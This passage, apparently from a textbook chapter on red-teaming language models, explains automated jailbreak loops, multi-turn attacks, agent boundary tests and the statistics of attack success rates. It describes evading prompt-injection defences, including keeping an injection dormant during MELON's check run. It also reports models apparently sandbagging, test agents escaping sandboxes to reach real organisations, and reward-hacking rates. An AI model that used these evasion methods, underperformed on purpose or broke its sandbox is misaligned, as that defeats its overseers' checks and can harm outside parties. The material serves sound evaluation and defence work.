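The cycle of attack and repair may have no natural end. Dheekonda and colleagues cite Microsoft's Phi-3 models, which remained vulnerable to new techniques after several rounds.

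### How an automated attack works

People can do all of this by hand, but programs now do much of the attacking. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (Kang, Rawls and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that most of these programs share, which has an attacker, a target and a judge. The attacker diagnoses why the last attack failed and proposes the next one.

1. The attacker starts with an attack xₖ, which is a message if it is playing the user, or a piece of planted content if it is playing an outsider.
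2. The target runs and produces a trajectory τₖ, which includes its replies, its actions and the state in which it leaves the system.
3. The judge J compares the trajectory with the attacker's task q and returns yₖ = J(q, τₖ), which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.
4. If the attack succeeded, the program saves it and stops. If it failed, a critic C works out what got in the way: cₖ = C(τₖ).
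5. A proposer P uses the diagnosis to write the next attack: xₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ, cₖ).
6. The program resets the target to its starting state and tries again, until the attack succeeds or the budget runs out.

Suppose the target is a phone company's assistant and the attacker wants it to take over a customer's account. The critic might report that the assistant stopped because nobody had confirmed the customer's identity, so the next attack would try to get past that check. Without the critic's report, the attacker would know only that the attack had failed.

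Kang and colleagues tested who should diagnose a failed attack and who should write the next one. They used simulated telecoms, office-workflow, customer-management and coding systems, and the same underlying model played every role within each comparison. Attacks succeeded on 57.3% of tasks when a separate critic diagnosed the failure and a separate proposer wrote the next attack. The success rate rose to 63.2% when the target diagnosed the failure in the same session in which it had just resisted the attack, but fell to 46.2% when the target also wrote the next attack.

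The target was a good critic because its session still contained everything it had read and done, plus its reasoning where available. Removing the reasoning lowered the success of later attacks by 6 to 17 percentage points. The target was a poor proposer, partly because it refused to help. Refusals occurred on 47.8% of tasks when the target wrote the attacks, compared with 13.9% when a separate attacker did.

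In one configuration, GPT-5.1's success rate in direct attacks fell from 85.5% to 60.6% when it had to write the attacks itself. Refusals explain only part of this drop, since the model refused on only 3.6% of tasks. It apparently also produced weak attacks without refusing. Kang and colleagues call this consistent with sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, but don't claim to know why the model did this.

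A low success rate in an automated exercise may mean that the attacking model was reluctant to attack. A team can count open refusals, but it will notice half-hearted attacks only if it reads some of the attacks or compares several attacking models. The attacker behind the 63.2% figure also had more access than many real attackers would have. Someone who hides instructions in an email, for example, can't ask the victim's assistant afterwards why it ignored them.

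### Human and automated attackers

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli et al., 2022) used attacks that people wrote by hand, while *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez et al., 2022) used one model to generate test questions for another. Zhu and Yang describe a shift since then from hand-crafted prompts to automated attacks. In PAIR, a well-known program, an attacking model rewrites its prompt in response to the target's answers. Another program, Tree of Attacks with Pruning, explores several lines of attack at once and drops the unpromising ones. Both need only an ordinary customer's access to the target.

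Microsoft's red team came to rely on both people and software as it tested 100 products. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that automation helped them cover more of the possible risks, and the team built a toolkit called PyRIT to do this. They still needed people to decide which risks mattered, assess answers in specialised fields such as medicine, and recognise harms that depend on a particular language or culture. They also found that attackers often don't need sophisticated mathematics, because simple prompts work.

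With toolkits like PyRIT, the operator has to choose the attacks, write code to combine them and interpret the output. Dheekonda and colleagues had an agent do most of this. The operator describes a goal in plain language, and the agent chooses from more than 45 attack methods, 450 ways of transforming a prompt (such as translating it or wrapping it in role-play) and 130 ways of scoring the answers. It then runs the attacks and writes up the findings. In a trial on Llama Scout, an open model from Meta, about 85% of the attacks succeeded, and no human wrote any code. The most severe finding came from a prompt that gave the model a made-up identity as a safety researcher.

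Dheekonda and colleagues say their agent cuts weeks of work to hours, though their company makes the tool. The 85% figure comes from one open model and might not carry over to a closed product with filters. The trial does show that someone with little programming skill can now run a large catalogue of known attacks. This helps small companies that want to test their own products, and presumably some attackers too. However, people invented the methods in the catalogue, and a person still chose the goals.

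An automated attacker can try thousands of phrasings that a person would find too tedious to type, and can repeat the whole search after every fix, so it is good at finding failures that depend on exact wording. But it detects only the failures its judge is set up to detect. If the judge checks only for malware, the attacker will miss a reply that reveals another customer's address, while a person would probably notice the leak and adjust the attack. People also know how a fraud or an illness unfolds in real life. However, they are expensive and get tired, and Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaTeaming*, point out that long sessions with harmful material can cause them psychological harm.

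Deng and colleagues tried to give an automated search some of the variety of human attackers. Their program rewrites each prompt as a particular character might write it, such as a political strategist, a historical revisionist, a yoga instructor or a stay-at-home mother. They started from up to 150 prompts and attacked six models. The personas produced higher success rates than an existing program, RainbowPlus, and kept the prompts varied, although the size of the improvement depended on the persona and the method. GPT-4o both wrote the attacks and judged them, so some of the improvement could reflect that model's particular standard for what counts as unsafe.

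They then built a version in which people write their own personas and work with the program, and 11 industry practitioners tried it. The program's suggestions led them to attacks they wouldn't have thought of, even when they didn't follow the suggestions closely. Participants who wrote a persona in the first person were more reluctant to escalate to harmful content than those who wrote about somebody else. Eleven people is a small group, but if the effect is real, a human team may attack a model less aggressively than a real attacker would, because its members dislike playing the part.

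### Where the test prompts come from

Both people and programs often start from a dataset of prompts that somebody else has written. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners and found three ways of making these datasets: writing prompts from scratch, adapting existing datasets, and taking prompts from people's interactions with models. Some practitioners make them to study the jailbreaks that users come up with, and others to fill a technical or regulatory gap.

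The makers of a dataset also decide what counts as harm. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues compare four widely used datasets and find that each defines harm differently. HH-RLHF, built on Anthropic's framework of helpfulness and harmlessness, relies on human preferences between outputs. AdvBench treats harm as a violation of the model's safety constraints. BeaverTails defines it in relation to successful jailbreaks and unsafe answers, and HarmBench uses a standard list of categories such as violence, hate and self-harm. The same model could therefore do well on one dataset and badly on another without any change in its behaviour.

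According to Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, the way practitioners think about risk leads them to overlook the context of use, the type of interaction and who the user is. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) gives a question about the right dose of a drug as an example of a harmless request with a high risk of unintended harm. The best answer to that question in a reference tool for pharmacists may be a bad one in a homework app for children, and a dataset that contains only the question doesn't show where it was asked.

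Red-teaming datasets also have a language gap. Most rely on English prompts, and most are made by institutions in richer countries. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite research in which language models assigned speakers of African-American English lower-prestige jobs and harsher criminal judgements than speakers of Standard American English. A team that wrote all its prompts in Standard American English would not find this difference.

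Automated red teaming can reproduce these gaps. Deng and colleagues took their starting prompts from HarmBench, so the harms chosen for HarmBench influenced where the search began, whatever persona the program adopted. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues recommend involving experts from the relevant field in defining harm and testing models in their context of use. That would make datasets slower to produce and harder to reuse, which may be why it isn't already normal practice.

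### Single prompts and whole conversations

On 13 November 2026, Anthropic argued that testing a model with single prompts can make it look safer than it is. People usually extract harmful information by escalating gradually, so a model may handle the first message well and still give a bad answer by the fifth. Business Standard describes one of the company's examples, in which a user presents a romance scam as an effort to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question looks harmless on its own, and the intention to target vulnerable people becomes clear only from the whole conversation.

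Anthropic recommends having one model play the user and respond to whatever the model under test says. Unlike a fixed script, this lets the conversation develop differently each time. The model under test fails if it gives an inappropriate reply at any point. Longer conversations give it more chances to fail, so results are comparable only between conversations of similar length.

Anthropic also objects to using refusals as a measure of safety. According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, the company considers it a failure to simply decline to talk to a user in crisis. A model that refused every question about suicide would score well if safety were measured by counting refusals, but it would leave people without help. The remedy, as in Scale's exercise, is to measure wrongful refusals as well as harmful answers.

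There is independent evidence for the argument about conversations. Researchers at Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 closed models from five companies with 30,090 single prompts and with 6,986 prompts spread over 1,456 conversations. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports success rates from 2.19% to 64.91% for single prompts and from 7.89% to 88.30% for conversations. (Despite the headline, these attacks were jailbreaks.) These are some of the individual results:

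| Model | Single prompts | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18.1% | 73.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning (xAI) | 34.1% | 88.3% |
| Nova Micro (Amazon) | 64.9% | 30.9% |

The two methods rank the models differently. GPT-5.4 did slightly better than Claude Opus 4.6 on single prompts and clearly worse in conversations, so a buyer who saw only the single-prompt scores might choose the wrong model. Results also depended on settings. Turning on Grok's reasoning mode cut its rate in conversations from 88.3% to 43.5%. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), the researchers found no public benchmark or model documentation showing this kind of variation.

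Nova Micro resisted attacks better in conversations than in single prompts. This is odd, because an attacker in a conversation can always open with the most effective single prompt, so conversations should be at least as dangerous. The result suggests that the two sets of attacks differed in more than length, which makes the comparison between the columns rougher than it looks. Still, five- or tenfold differences are hard to explain that way.

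I would not conclude that single prompts are worthless.

### Testing agents

When testing an agent, the team has to judge the sequence of actions, because a polite reply may follow a harmful act. In Zhu and Yang's bill-paying example, the agent normally retrieves the bill, extracts the details, verifies the account, starts the transfer and confirms the payment. Hidden instructions may insert extra steps, and someone who read only the final message, which might say the bill is paid, would miss a theft carried out in those steps.

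The most reliable way to judge an attack is to check what changed in the system. In Kang and colleagues' simulations, a program inspects the state of the system after each run and counts an attack only if it achieved the malicious goal. An attempted theft counts if the agent moved the money, whether its text sounded alarming or careful. To measure how far a failed attack got, Zhu and Yang list in advance the tool calls that would lead to the harmful result. They use this list only to measure progress, since an agent may reach the same result by another route.

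Suppose a shop gives an agent access to its orders and allows it to refund up to £100. A red team would first find out which tools the agent can use, whose records it can open and what it can change. The team might discover that the tool for reading orders can also edit delivery addresses, which nobody intended. These findings show what an attacker would gain by taking control of the agent.

Boundary tests then check the limits of the agent's authority. The testers ask for a refund of £100, then £101, and then two refunds of £60 on the same order. The agent may apply the £100 limit to a single refund but fail to apply it to two smaller refunds that together exceed it. The testers might also ask about another customer's purchase while logged in as themselves.

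A multi-step chain combines actions that are each allowed. For example, a customer might change the delivery address, report the parcel missing and ask for a replacement. Each request is routine, but together they may amount to fraud. To catch this, the judge needs the whole history, including earlier conversations if the agent remembers them.

Finally, the team tests malformed tool calls. A tool call is the structured request an agent sends to another program, and it is malformed if, for example, the order number is missing or the amount is negative. The testers check whether the shop's software rejects such a request or acts on it. They can also make the refund tool report an error after it has paid, to see whether the agent tries again and pays twice.

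When an agent writes software, the team also has to judge whether that software is dangerous, and Oathout and colleagues recommend that cybersecurity experts do this. The results may not apply in other settings, however. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who studies AI evaluation, told NPR that widening a test from a model to a system, and then to several agents, adds more sources of variation to the results. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of control over AI, said that it is very hard to make results informative beyond the specific settings of a test.

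Tests of agents can also harm outsiders. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had left an isolated test environment and reached Hugging Face's live systems. Anthropic then reviewed its own records and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. Later that month, agents in a test by the British government's AISI took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. It found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance. It now requires a specific justification for internet access and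 is introducing live monitoring. Under similar rules in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), external testers of its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards should keep the internet off by default, verify the sandbox before each evaluation, state in the prompt what is out of bounds, and have a monitor that ends any run that breaks those limits. They should also confirm that each task is solvable, because an agent given an impossible task will often look for another way to complete it.

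## What an attack success rate measures

Most published red-team results are percentages. To get one, a tester runs a set of attacks, has a judge decide which of them worked, and divides the number that worked by the total. The result depends on the model, but also on what the tester asked for, how many times they asked and how strict the judge was, although people read it as a fact about the model alone.

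Chouldechova and colleagues examined several widely cited jailbreaking studies and argue that many comparisons between attack success rates don't support the conclusions people draw from them. They object to claims that one system is safer than another because its rate is lower, or that one attack is stronger because its rate is higher. Their criticism doesn't apply to exercises that only set out to find examples of failure.

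### What goes into the rate

The threat model described earlier has three parts: a success criterion s, a distribution D of harmful requests, and the conditions C under which the attacker works. To calculate an attack success rate, a tester also needs an aggregation rule, which determines how the results of single attempts combine into a verdict on each request.

Take a request g, drawn at random from D, and the system's response R. If the attacker gets one attempt, the quantity of interest is

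α₁ = Pr[s(g, R) = 1]

which is the chance that a single response to a random request is a real success. Chouldechova and colleagues call this the one-shot rate. If the attacker gets K attempts and needs only one of them to work, the quantity becomes

α_K = Pr[s(g, Rₖ) = 1 for at least one k from 1 to K]

which they call "Top-1 of K". Some studies use yet another rule, in which they try each of several prompt templates on every request and report the rate of the best template. That rule suits an attacker who wants one reusable trick.

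The published attack success rate is only an estimate of α. Its name is a little misleading, because most jailbreaking studies report the share of goals the attacker reached, not the share of attacks that worked. A tester who tries 50 attacks for each of 100 goals, and succeeds exactly once per goal, can report 100% by goal or 2% by attack.

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. Conceptual coherence requires that the two underlying quantities be worth comparing, and measurement validity requires that each rate be a good estimate of its quantity. They explain coherence with a medical trial. Nobody would compare two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one, and enrolling more patients wouldn't fix the mismatch. If the hospital recorded some deaths wrongly, the trial would have a validity problem.

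### One attempt or many

Chouldechova and colleagues found a comparison similar to the drug example in a well-known paper by Huang and colleagues. Huang's team compared their own jailbreaking method, Generation Exploitation, with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which searches for a string of text to add to the request. On Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta, they reported success rates of 89% for their method and 31% for GCG.

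GCG improved the string for each request over 500 steps, and then the researchers took a single response. Generation Exploitation kept the wording of the request the same and varied the settings that control how randomly the model picks its next word. For each request, it took eight responses at each of 49 settings, and a scoring program chose the most promising of the 392 to show the judge. The 89% is therefore roughly the chance that at least one response in 392 was harmful, while the 31% is the chance for one response.

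The number of attempts matters a great deal. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If p is 1%, at least one of 100 attempts will succeed 63% of the time (1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63), and at least one of 392 will succeed 98% of the time. An attack that works once in a hundred tries can easily score higher than one that works 31 times in a hundred if it gets many more attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would have counted GCG as successful if any of 392 strings from its 500 steps had worked.

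They also reran the experiment to test whether the randomness settings had an effect by themselves, taking 49 responses to each of the same 100 requests at every setting. For the 13B model, a single response succeeded about 20% of the time at all but the most random settings. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose as the settings became more random.

The average success rate hardly changed because more randomness made many requests less likely to succeed but gave a small chance to others that had practically none. Over 49 tries, however, a request with a small chance on each try often succeeds at least once.

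Suppose attacks on each of two systems succeed 10% of the time. The first system has a 10% chance of failing on each attempt, whatever the request, while the second always fails on a tenth of the requests and never on the rest. A test that tries each request once can't distinguish the two systems. After ten attempts per request, though, the attacker has succeeded at least once on about 65% of requests against the first system (1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65) and still on only 10% against the second.

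Which of the two systems is safer depends on the attacker. Someone who is willing to try many times, and doesn't much mind what they get, should do better against the system that fails evenly. Someone whose request is in the tenth that the other system fails on gets an answer from it on the first try. A developer would want to know which requests are in that tenth, because it can probably fix those failures, and a single average doesn't show which they are.

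Repeating an undisguised request can also work about as well as using a jailbreak. Chu and colleagues evaluated 17 jailbreaking methods and counted each as successful on a request if any of about 50 attempts worked, but they tried the original, undisguised requests only once each. On Llama 2 7B Chat, 31% of those requests succeeded. Chouldechova and colleagues gave the model the same 160 requests 50 times each, with highly random sampling, and 83% succeeded at least once. The best jailbreak in the original study reached 88% on this model, and most of the others stayed below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, researchers who make 50 attempts per request with a new jailbreak should show that it works better than repeating the original request 50 times before they announce it.

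The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but they often aren't. If a system always gives the same answer to the same prompt, sending that prompt a hundred times tests no more than sending it once. The formula also leaves out what an attacker learns from each failure, which can make the hundredth attempt much better than the first.

### Requests that aren't harmful

Two attack success rates based on the same number of attempts may still be poor measures of safety. One common reason is that the test requests don't represent the harm the researchers had in mind.

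Chu and colleagues wrote their 160 requests to break the usage policies of large AI providers. One request filed under adult content asks for tips on using adult dating apps, which no reasonable reading of those policies forbids. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. They decided that complying with one would clearly break the policy, that seven were borderline and that two were clearly fine. Many of the ten only asked whether the model was able to do something forbidden. Chu's team reported success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in this category "despite OpenAI's explicit prohibition", but answering a permitted question doesn't break the policy.

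A jailbreak can also turn a harmful request into a harmless one. *ClearHarm* (Hollinsworth, McKenzie et al., 2025) gives the example of a request for a program that posts hate speech automatically. Without the word "hate", it becomes an ordinary programming question, and ChatGPT answers it in detail. The answer would be useful to someone who wanted to spread hate, yet any developer's policy would allow it. If testers count such answers as successes, attacks that reword requests heavily look very effective.

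Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore built a dataset of requests that are useful only for causing harm, such as questions about making chemical or biological weapons. A model should refuse these however the user phrases them. The researchers found it harder to get harmful answers to these requests than to those in existing datasets. The approach solves the rewording problem for the worst cases, but it helps little in fields like computer security, where Scale's testers found that attackers and defenders ask for nearly the same things.

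### Judges that make mistakes

The other common validity problem is the judge. Judges make the same two kinds of error as monitors, so the same two measures apply. Recall is now the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and the false positive rate is the share of failed attacks that the judge counts as successes. If p is the true one-shot rate, then on average

observed rate = p × recall + (1 − p) × false positive rate

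Suppose an attack succeeds 5% of the time, and the judge has a recall of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.05. The observed success rate is 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0925, or 9.25%. Although the judge's error rates seem low, the observed rate is nearly double the true rate, and slightly more than half of the recorded successes are false positives.

Such a judge also makes improvements look smaller. If the developer halves the true rate to 2.5%, the observed rate falls only to about 7.1%, and even if the developer fixes the problem completely, the observed rate will still be 5%. A tester who knows the judge's error rates can recover the true rate by subtracting the false positive rate from the observed rate and dividing by the difference between recall and the false positive rate. Here that gives (0.0925 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 0.05, the true rate. To learn the error rates, someone has to check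 a sample of the judge's verdicts by hand.

Comparisons become even harder when the judge makes different mistakes on different systems. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both truly fail 50% of the time, and a judge that is right about 80% of the responses from each. On average, the judge would report a failure rate of 46% for one system and 60% for the other. These figures imply a recall of 0.76 and a false positive rate of 0.16 on the first system, and 0.90 and 0.30 on the second. Because the judge's accuracy is the same on both, readers of a paper that reported only accuracy could not tell that its errors differed.

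The choice of judge can change which model looks safer. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested a jailbreak on two Anthropic models and scored it with two judges. Its success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a judge that followed fixed rules, but 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet under a judge based on ChatGPT. They also noticed that both kinds of judge often misclassified a harmless style of response from an older model, Claude 2.1, as harmful, which rarely happened with other models.

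The jailbreaking method can also affect how often the judge errs. Some methods add strings of nonsense that confuse the model, which may then produce text that looks like compliance but contains nothing usable. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the judge's error rates separately for each system and each method, which they say studies rarely do.

Repeated attempts make it more likely that a judge's error will be counted as a successful attack. If a system that never gives a harmful answer is tested with 50 attempts per request, and the judge has a 5% false positive rate with independent mistakes, the chance of at least one false success on a request is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. In practice, a judge's mistakes on similar responses are probably correlated, which would make the effect smaller. Still, some of the 83% that Chouldechova and colleagues got by repeating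 plain requests may be false positives, because they treat the judge as perfect in that part of their argument.

### When no attack succeeds

One genuine success is enough to show that a system can fail. In November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, published a covert test of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock*, all four refused at first, but each produced an attack plan after less than 12 hours of jailbreaking. Four tests are too few to estimate a success rate well, but they show that investigators could get past the refusals.

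A run of failed attacks is much harder to interpret. Suppose a team makes 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. If the true success rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. So the team can rule out rates well above 1% with reasonable confidence, but it can't rule out 1% or anything lower. After n independent attempts without a success, the highest rate compatible with the result at the 95% confidence level is about 3/n.

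An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts against a system with a true success rate of 1% has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. One person could make that many attempts in an evening. The same system could still show no successful attacks in a test of 300 attempts.

The calculation also assumes that the 300 attempts were independent. If the team wrote 30 versions of each of ten ideas, and all versions of an idea succeed or fail together, the team has in effect made only ten independent attempts. The highest success rate compatible with the results is then about 26%.

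*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports a similar result on a larger scale. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four models. It was looking for universal jailbreaks, which it defines as attacks that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field, such as chemical weapons. It found 448 for xAI's Grok 4.5, 249 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

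For the 1,000 random attacks, the rule of thumb puts the highest success rate compatible with the results at about 0.3%. The calculation can't simply include the expert-guided attacks, because experts build on what they already know and their attempts aren't random draws. The 0.3% also applies only to attacks assembled the same way, from more than 60 publicly documented techniques.

FAR.AI announced that the two models "did not fail once", but the definition of a universal jailbreak does not support so broad a claim. An attack that worked on half of the chemical weapons requests would not have counted, so a model could have given many harmful answers and still scored zero. The difference between the models is still too large to be chance. FAR.AI estimates that finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and would cost more than $14,200 for either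 of the other two. A price is useful because readers can compare it with what an attacker might be willing to spend.

### Reading Gray Swan's tracker

In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public website of safety results. It covers 17 benchmarks and 78 models. Reading it is good practice because its percentages measure several different things.

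Gray Swan measures how well the safeguards of 54 models resist jailbreaks related to chemical and biological weapons, and reports the chance of a break in one attempt. For indirect prompt injection, the figures are the chance of a compromise within 15 attacks, according to iAfrica. Gray Swan also runs public contests, and for the one it held in November 2026, it divided the number of breaks by the number of messages participants sent.

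| Test | What the percentage counts | Some results |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical misuse safeguards | Chance of a break within one attempt | GPT-6.2 Astra 1.4%; GPT-6.2 Sol 2.3%; Gemini 4 Neon 5.7% |
| Biological misuse safeguards | Chance of a break within one attempt | GPT-6.2 Astra 2.9%; GPT-6.2 Sol 3.3%; Gemini 4 Neon 6.2% |
| Indirect prompt injection | Chance of a compromise within 15 attacks | Gemini 4 Argon 2.3%; Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5%; Kimi K3.1 Pro 64.7%; Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% |
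| November contest | Breaks per message | GPT-6.1 Terra 0.3%; Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 11.4% |
| Reward hacking | Share of runs in which an agent cheated | GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8%; Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 4.1%; Grok 4.7 50.9%; Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8% |

The reward hacking figures measure how often an agent cheats on an ordinary task that nobody has tampered with. They aren't attack success rates, so they don't show how well Gemini 3.8 Flash would resist an attacker.

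The safest comparisons are between models within one row. Injections succeeded far more often against Nemotron, an open-weight model from Nvidia, than against the two Gemini models, and neither chance nor a moderately bad judge could plausibly explain a gap of 94.3% to 2.3%. Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon differ by only 0.2 percentage points. It would take roughly 45,000 independent test cases per model to distinguish a difference that small from chance, so it would be unwise to call Argon the safer of the two.

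When attack success rates are low, even a few false positives matter. GPT-6.2 Astra's measured rate on chemical weapons is 1.4% and Gemini 4 Neon's is 5.7%, so Neon appears about four times as likely to fail. If the judge had a recall of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 1% on both models, the true rates would be about 0.4% and 5.3%, making Neon roughly twelve times as likely to fail. Astra's rate is lower in both cases, but the ratio is unreliable.

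Comparing the chemical row with the biological one is riskier, although both measure breaks within one attempt. Astra's biological figure is twice its chemical figure, which might mean that its biological safeguards are weaker, or only that the biological requests were easier to get answered. Chouldechova and colleagues warn about this problem and compare it to giving a beginner's exam in one subject and a graduate exam in another. Comparing the two fields would make sense if the requests reflected what real users ask about each.

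Gemini 4 Carbon's 2.5% for injection and GPT-6.2 Astra's 2.9% for biological weapons do not show that the two models are about equally secure. Astra's figure is for one attempt. Over 15 independent attempts, it would rise to 36% if every request were equally likely to succeed, or stay at 2.9% if the same few requests always succeeded and the rest never did. iAfrica reports that the tracker found chemical and biological safeguards weakening under sustained pressure, so Astra's rate over 15 attempts is presumably above 2.9%.

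Carbon's figure needs converting in the other direction, from a set of 15 attacks to a single attack. If there is a 2.5% chance that at least one of the 15 succeeds, their average chance of success is between about 0.17%, a fifteenth of that figure, and 2.5%. Even a more precise estimate would not make the two results comparable, because their threat models differ. In one, an outsider is trying to take over somebody else's agent, and in the other, a user wants help with a weapon.

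People who repeat the numbers can also leave out the condition of 15 attacks. Fakti.bg, a Bulgarian news site, labeled the injection figures only as "attack success rates". A reader would naturally think that 94.3% of attacks on Nemotron worked, when the average attack could have succeeded as little as 6.3% of the time.

Most of the gap between Nemotron's 11.4% in the November contest and the 94.3% result could come from how successes were counted. If each message had an independent 11.4% chance of success, at least one of 15 messages would succeed 84% of the time. This doesn't prove that the two results agree, because the contest used different attackers.

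The contest totals also show that the assumption of equal, independent attempts can fit real people badly. Participants sent 5.7 million messages and produced 157,308 breaks, or 2.8% per message. If every message had the same independent chance of success, someone who sent 100 messages would have a 94% chance of at least one break. The 4,508 participants sent more than 1,200 messages each on average, but only 1,179, about 26%, broke a model. Many of the others may have given up after a few messages. Skill also probably varied a lot, in which case 2.8% overstates the danger from a typical participant and understates the danger from the best ones.

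## What it means that a safeguard withstood testing

When a developer announces that testers failed to break a safeguard, readers tend to conclude that criminals will fail too. Written out, the argument goes like this:

1. Skilled people attacked the safeguard.
2. They had enough time and access.
3. They failed.
4. So real attackers will fail.

The conclusion wouldn't strictly follow even if the first three statements were true. Observing n failed attacks and no successes rules out only success rates above about 3/n, and someone may later invent a better attack. The argument could still be good enough to act on, depending on how well supported its premises are.

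### Attackers who adapt to the defence

When a safeguard has withstood testing, often nobody with much skill has attacked that particular safeguard. Researchers who propose a new defence commonly test it on a list of old jailbreaks, or run a general-purpose attack program without adjusting it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), a team from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, put 12 recent defences through a harder test in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They attacked each one adaptively, choosing and tuning the attack to suit the defence.

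They used four kinds of attack, all of which repeat the loop of attacking, scoring and revising described earlier.

- A gradient attack calculates from the model's internals how changes to the text would affect the answer. Nasr and colleagues found this kind unreliable on language models.
- A reinforcement-learning attack has a language model write the prompts and trains it on their scores, so that it improves against this particular defence.
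- A search attack keeps the most successful prompts, has a language model write variations on them, and repeats.
- In a human attack, people write and refine the prompts. More than 500 took part in an online competition.

Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The adaptive attacks succeeded far more often, and the researchers checked the successes by hand to make sure the attacks hadn't merely fooled the scoring program.

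| Kind of defence | What it does | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO) | Adds text that keeps the model on its proper task | Above 95% |
| Training (Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign) | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% to 100% |
| Filtering (Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard) | Uses a separate classifier to screen inputs or outputs | Above 90% for three, 71% for PIGuard |
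| Hidden checks (Data Sentinel, MELON) | Runs a secret test that an injected instruction should disturb | Data Sentinel failed in every case; MELON 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew its design |

The fixed attacks that come with the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign.

Some successful injections presented the malicious task as something the agent had to do before it could finish the user's task. Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the outside content, doesn't help much against this, because obeying the injection looks like part of carrying out the request. Filters also had trouble because many injections looked like ordinary office instructions, and a filter strict enough to catch them would have blocked a lot of harmless text too.

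Knowing how a defence works can make an attack more successful. MELON, a defence against prompt injection, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless request to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, they probably came from an injection. An attacker who knew this could add a condition that kept the injection inactive during the second run, which raised the attack's success rate from 76% to 95%. Nasr and colleagues follow the long-standing security rule of assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works.

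The search program succeeded in 69% of a selected set of scenarios, and the human participants succeeded in 100%. The human figure combines all participants, so it doesn't measure how well a typical one would do. Still, the result suggests that a safeguard tested only against automated attacks hasn't yet been tested against the strongest ones.

These results are limited evidence about commercial products. The researchers mostly attacked one defence at a time, while large providers combine several. However, the researchers report that stacking filters did not stop their attacks. Their program could also see the confidence score of the filter it was attacking, which a real service might not reveal. And they deliberately assumed ample computing power to test whether each defence could be broken at all, leaving open how much effort it took.

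### Why old attacks make a safeguard look strong

Suppose there are 1,000 ways to attack a model, and a safeguard stops 990 of them. A tester tries 100 well-known ones, all of which are among the 990, and reports an attack success rate of 0%. An attacker who keeps trying new methods will eventually find one of the ten that work.

The tester's 100 attacks were a poor sample because they were well known. Developers can read the same papers and forum posts, and some train their defences on the attacks that testers later use. This is a bigger problem for safeguards than for most machine-learning products because attackers deliberately look for unfamiliar cases. A product that does well on familiar cases is still useful when most of the cases it handles are familiar. Nasr and colleagues say that defences reporting near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks are often among the easiest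 to break with new attacks.

Fixed attacks can also exaggerate the progress from one model to the next if they were designed to defeat the older model. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns about this type of comparison. The attacking programs that generated its fixed jailbreak set were instructed to get past earlier GPT models, so OpenAI expected those models to score worse.

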